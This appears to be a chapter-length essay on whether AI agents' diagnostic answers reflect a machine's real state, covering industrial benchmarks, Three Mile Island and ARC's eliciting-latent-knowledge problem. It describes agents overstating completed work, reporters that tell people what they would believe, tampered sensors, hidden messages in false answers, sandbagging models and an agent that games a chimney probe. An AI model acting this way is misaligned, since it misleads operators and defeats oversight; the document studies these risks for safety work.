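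## Does the answer to a diagnostic question describe the machine's real state?

Operators also ask the AI agent questions, such as "why did the beam current drop at two o'clock?" A wrong answer can be harder to notice than a wrong command, because a command usually has a visible effect on the machine, while an answer changes only what the operator believes. The error may go unnoticed until someone acts on it. To answer, the agent has to cross what Norman called the gulf of evaluation by translating the machine's state into the operator's terms, and it has access only to the part of that state that sensors record.

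### From a question to a cause

In a hypothetical example, the power supply of one magnet in a storage ring falters for two seconds. The magnet's current falls from 100 to 92 amperes, some electrons hit the wall of the beam pipe, and the beam current drops from 500 to 440 milliamperes. The operator notices only the drop in beam current.

To answer a diagnostic question, the agent has to choose channels, a time window and something to compare the readings with, then make a claim about the cause. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a graph that looks correct, without an error message.

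The dip in the magnet's current appears only in the readback channel. The setpoint channel stayed at 100 amperes throughout, so an agent that mistook it for a measurement would report that the magnet was steady.

An operator who asks about "two o'clock" could mean the morning or the afternoon, and may have rounded the time from 1:56. If the archive uses Universal Time and the agent doesn't convert, a request made in California will return readings from seven or eight hours too early, and the agent may explain a different disturbance.

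Averaging can hide the dip even in data from the right channel and the right time. A fall of 8 amperes for 2 seconds lowers a one-minute average by 8 × 2/60 ≈ 0.27 amperes, which looks like noise. The minimum for each minute would show the dip, but only if the archive took a reading during it. An archive that takes one reading every 10 seconds has a one-in-five chance of recording a two-second event.

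The agent also needs a baseline. If the ring ran at 500 milliamperes for 21 hours of the previous day and had no beam for the other three, the day's average was 437.5 milliamperes. An agent that compared a reading of 440 with that average would conclude that the current had not dropped.

The claim about the cause is the hardest part. Suppose the pressure in the beam pipe rose as the current fell. Gas scatters electrons out of the beam, so a leak could have caused the drop. But electrons that hit the wall also release gas, so the drop could have caused the pressure rise. Here the magnet caused both, and an agent that named the pressure as the cause would send the operator to look for a leak. The order of events would help to identify the cause, but not if the archive's readings are 10 seconds apart.

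Some channels will also look like possible causes of the drop by coincidence. If an agent searches 10,000 channels and each has a 1% chance of moving unusually in any given minute, about 100 will do so in the minute of the drop by chance alone, so an agent that looks for any change will always find something to report.

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether language models can infer causes from recordings of industrial robot arms. Its questions cover the robot's state, the effect of an intervention, what would have happened otherwise, and what to do. None of the six models tested scored above 50% on the structured levels (guessing scores 0). The model that led on the first three kinds of question came fourth on deciding what to do, so a model that describes a machine well may still give poor advice about it.

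### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mistook a command for a measurement. According to *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), the accident began when the main feedwater pump failed, leaving nothing to remove heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically.

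The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators had the equivalent of a setpoint without a readback. The commission also blamed inadequate training and several wrong decisions for turning "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident. It also noted that nobody had programmed the training simulator to reproduce the conditions the operators faced.

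The crew also misread the emergency cooling. According to the commission's account, quoted in an article published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), an operator saw fourteen seconds into the accident that the emergency feed pumps were running. But a closed valve on each line kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to realise what was wrong. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

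An AI operator might have done better with the emergency cooling, because it can read a valve's channel as easily as a pump's, and a paper tag can't hide a channel from it. The relief valve would have been harder. If asked whether the valve was closed, the AI would have found a signal that agreed with the light and answered yes, even if it had read the best available channel at the right time. To discover the mistake, it would have had to check, without being asked, a reading that depends on the valve's position in some other way, such as the temperature of the pipe downstream.

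### How well agents diagnose equipment

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 questions about four chillers and two air handlers that cool data centres. The agents could search 2.3 million sensor readings, records of how such equipment fails, and 11 years of maintenance orders. When a supervising agent chose each step after seeing the last result, the best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. When the agents planned every step in advance, GPT-4.1 completed 38%, and the best model under that method completed 46%. This is a warning for the fourth view, since a plan that an operator can review in full may suit diagnosis badly, because what to check next often depends on the last reading.

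One question is how much energy Chiller 9 will use in a certain week. The chiller was switched off in the preceding days, so its power readings are all 0.0. The correct answer is that the data cannot support a forecast, but an agent could easily feed the zeros into a forecasting tool and report the result. In a real plant, the zeros could also mean that the meter had failed.

Patel and colleagues analysed 881 records of agents at work and found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. Letting agents ask the supervising agent for clarification raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%. But on a separate set of 15 questions about faults in a metro train's compressor, agents completed only 26.7%. The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures cluster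 in tasks that require an agent to count across documents, combine several sources or work out how pieces of equipment are connected. Explaining a beam loss requires at least combining sources and working out how the equipment is connected.

The models in the original test are now old, but newer tests also show large gaps. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026), 12 models diagnosed a simulated espresso machine with eight sensors and nine possible faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was right most often, 61.1% of the time. Three small and medium-sized open models scored 13–15%, barely above the 11% expected by chance. The models usually recognised a broken heating element within a guess or two, but needed 4.2 guesses on average to find scale in the water circuit, which shows up only through its effects on flow and volume.

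The simulation also told the agents whether each guess was right, which no plant does. McCabe and colleagues found that when a model's first diagnoses varied a lot between attempts, it took about 4.9 turns to find the fault, compared with 2.5 when the diagnoses were consistent. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful warning to report to the operator, as it is when an agent translates a command.

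### A language model on top of a diagnostic tool

Engineers can have a conventional program diagnose the fault and a language model combine that diagnosis with other evidence. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this with seven current models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The models had to classify 150 runs as normal or as one of five faults.

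| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the tool's diagnosis (average) | 77.4% |
| The tool alone | 83.3% |
| Whichever of the two was right, chosen in hindsight | 92.8% |

The tool helped the models, but reading the tool's diagnosis directly would have served the operator better. The models' main mistake was to ignore the tool's correct diagnoses. In 295 cases the tool was right and the model's own diagnosis was wrong, and in 140 of these the model's final answer was still wrong. In 99 cases only the model was right, and in 15 of these the tool misled it. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the tool's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them but abandoned three-quarters of its own correct diagnoses when the tool was wrong.

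Telling the models to weigh the two sources did not help, and reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis lowered the average to 72.2%. Kim chose a tool that made enough errors to study, so the gap may differ with other tools. The prompt also stated that the tool's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. A control room can avoid much of the problem by displaying the tool's diagnosis next to the language model's.

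Better evidence also made models harder to mislead. In tests on bearing vibrations, Kim gave the models the frequencies that each kind of damage should produce and the signal strength at those frequencies. Wrong advice then overturned their correct diagnoses about 25 percentage points less often on average. Merely regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem had no clear effect.

### The guarded vault

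In all these tests, the researchers knew which fault was present. The problem is harder when a model has information about the machine that the people training it lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded. Roughly, they say a model knows a fact if part of its computation tracks that fact and this improves its predictions.

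"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that runs a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would look perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the picture in some form, so the system would contain the information that the diamond is gone.

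Engineers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe and answers with that.

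Let o be what the sensors show, z the predictor's internal state, and h(o) the answer a person gives after seeing o. Training minimises the average of

loss(reporter's answer, h(o))

over the cases that people have checked. The human simulator always answers h(o), so its loss is zero. The direct translator gives the true answer as far as z contains it. Wherever people are right, that answer is also h(o), so its loss is zero too, and the training has no reason to prefer either one.

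The answer to a diagnostic question can differ from the machine's real state. Suppose a plant's predictor tracks a relief valve's real position to forecast the temperature of the pipe downstream, but the people who check the answers look only at the valve's indicator light.

| Situation | Checked answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve closes on command | Closed | Closed | Closed |
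| The valve is open and has had no command to close | Open | Open | Open |
| The valve sticks open after a command to close | Closed | Open | Closed |

A thousand cases like the first two would not distinguish the reporters. If the third enters the training data with its wrong label, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly, and checking more answers in the same way would make this worse.

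### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC is looking for a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so a remedy fails if anyone can describe a plausible case that defeats it, even an unlikely one. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. The last two rows of this table come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, and the others come from the original report.

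| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who staged the tampering supply the answer | A reporter that copies a fooled observer gets it wrong | The reporter reasons like a very well-informed person, and fails only on tricks that no person understands |
| Penalise complex or slow reporters | Looking up a fact may take less work than simulating a person | In a very large predictor, finding the fact may take more work |
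| Penalise use of the predictor's last results | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | It may be clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen |
| Penalise inconsistent answers to similar cases | The simulator's answer changes when tampering becomes invisible | The reporter learns to tell a consistent false story |
| Reward answers that vary with hidden facts | The simulator gives one answer whenever the sensors look the same | The reporter picks at random among the answers that fit the sensors |
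| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides the information in the wording of false answers |

In the third and least obvious counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then waits to see whether the theft is possible. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter trained to answer early can therefore report what people will believe before it can report whether the diamond will be safe.

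These counterexamples show that the remedies can fail, but not that they usually would. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

The first remedy looks much more promising in a plant than in the vault. Engineers can dismantle a valve after an incident to see whether it was open. In a simulator, they can make a valve stick, leave its indicator light unchanged and train the reporter on the valve's true position. Despite its title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives this approach some theoretical support by proving that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give an AI system an incentive to answer honestly. But engineers can stage only the failures they think of, and they most need an honest reporter when a failure is one they didn't foresee.

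### Recent experiments

Researchers have tested whether they can find information inside a language model that it leaves out of its answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained a cue such as the name Bob. Simple statistical readouts of the models' middle layers often recovered the correct answer even when the models answered incorrectly. This suggests that the correct answer can remain inside a model in a form that is easy to read.

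Later experiments used models trained to keep a secret word, and censored models, which withheld knowledge that nobody had planted for the test. Another experiment recovered nearly all the ability of models that had learned to underperform. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that nobody had built the models to resist the methods. The methods may therefore fail on a model whose training happens to make its knowledge hard to read. These experiments also concerned facts people already knew, which let the researchers score the results.

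*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight and telling it how good the evaluator is at each level. After training, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. For the relief valve, some training answers might come from people who saw only the light and others from people who had inspected the valve. The method depends on the model extending this pattern correctly beyond the best evaluator in its training. The model might instead learn to give the answer that a very careful person would believe, which is still a form of human simulation.

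### Auditing the evidence

Control-room agents arguably don't have this problem yet. The agent at the Advanced Light Source reads named channels that any operator could read, and Hellert and colleagues report that each run leaves logs, data files and notebooks that contain the code. An engineer who doubts an answer can check which channel the agent used, then replace the setpoint with the readback and the averages with minima.

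Software can make such records more useful. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents compare a signal with known examples of every possible fault and propose further measurements when the evidence is inconclusive. A separate controller checks that they followed the procedure and records the investigation. This should discourage an agent from stopping at the first fault that fits. Nguyen and colleagues report that their system scored better overall than the systems they compared it with, on bearing and motor faults and on a customer's data.

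For the beam-current question, the critic is mostly right. An audit would show whether the agent used the wrong channel, time window, average or baseline. It would help less with the cause, because the archive may show that the pressure rose and the current fell but not which happened first. The auditor can also use the agent's explanation as a clue. In the espresso-machine tests, an independent model rated explanations over 24% higher for soundness on successful turns than on unsuccessful ones, though a sound explanation can still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

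An audit cannot catch a misleading sensor if it only compares an agent's answer with that sensor's recorded signal. At Three Mile Island, the answer would have matched the signal. The audit would also have needed other readings that respond to the valve in a different way. If a tank receives 80 litres per minute and its outlet meter also reads 80, but the level is falling by 30 litres per minute, water must be escaping elsewhere or an instrument must be wrong, whatever the indicator lights show.

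Evidence is also harder to audit when part of it comes from a learned model. The agents in AssetOpsBench already call a pretrained forecasting model. An auditor can see the model's input readings and the number it outputs, but not what it represents internally. If engineers use such a model to estimate a quantity that no sensor measures, and train it on estimates that people have accepted, their situation is close to the one in the vault.

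The resemblance to the vault is even closer when the agent has write access. Suppose an agent adjusts a furnace to reduce the pollution measured by a probe in the chimney. It may find a setting at which the dirtiest gas flows past the probe without touching it. This can happen without anyone designing the agent to deceive, because a search for low readings will favour such a setting if one exists. The log would accurately record the probe's readings, and all of them would agree with the agent's answer that pollution had fallen.

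Extra sensors protect better against faults than against an agent that searches for settings that produce good readings. If a valve sticks and its indicator light is wrong, a second reading that depends on different physics has a good chance of exposing the fault, because nothing is making the two readings agree. But an agent rewarded for both readings may find a setting that makes both look right. To guard against this, engineers can leave some instruments out of the agent's objective and send people to inspect the equipment. Christiano and colleagues also recommend using many independent sensors, but they expect that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that defeat them.
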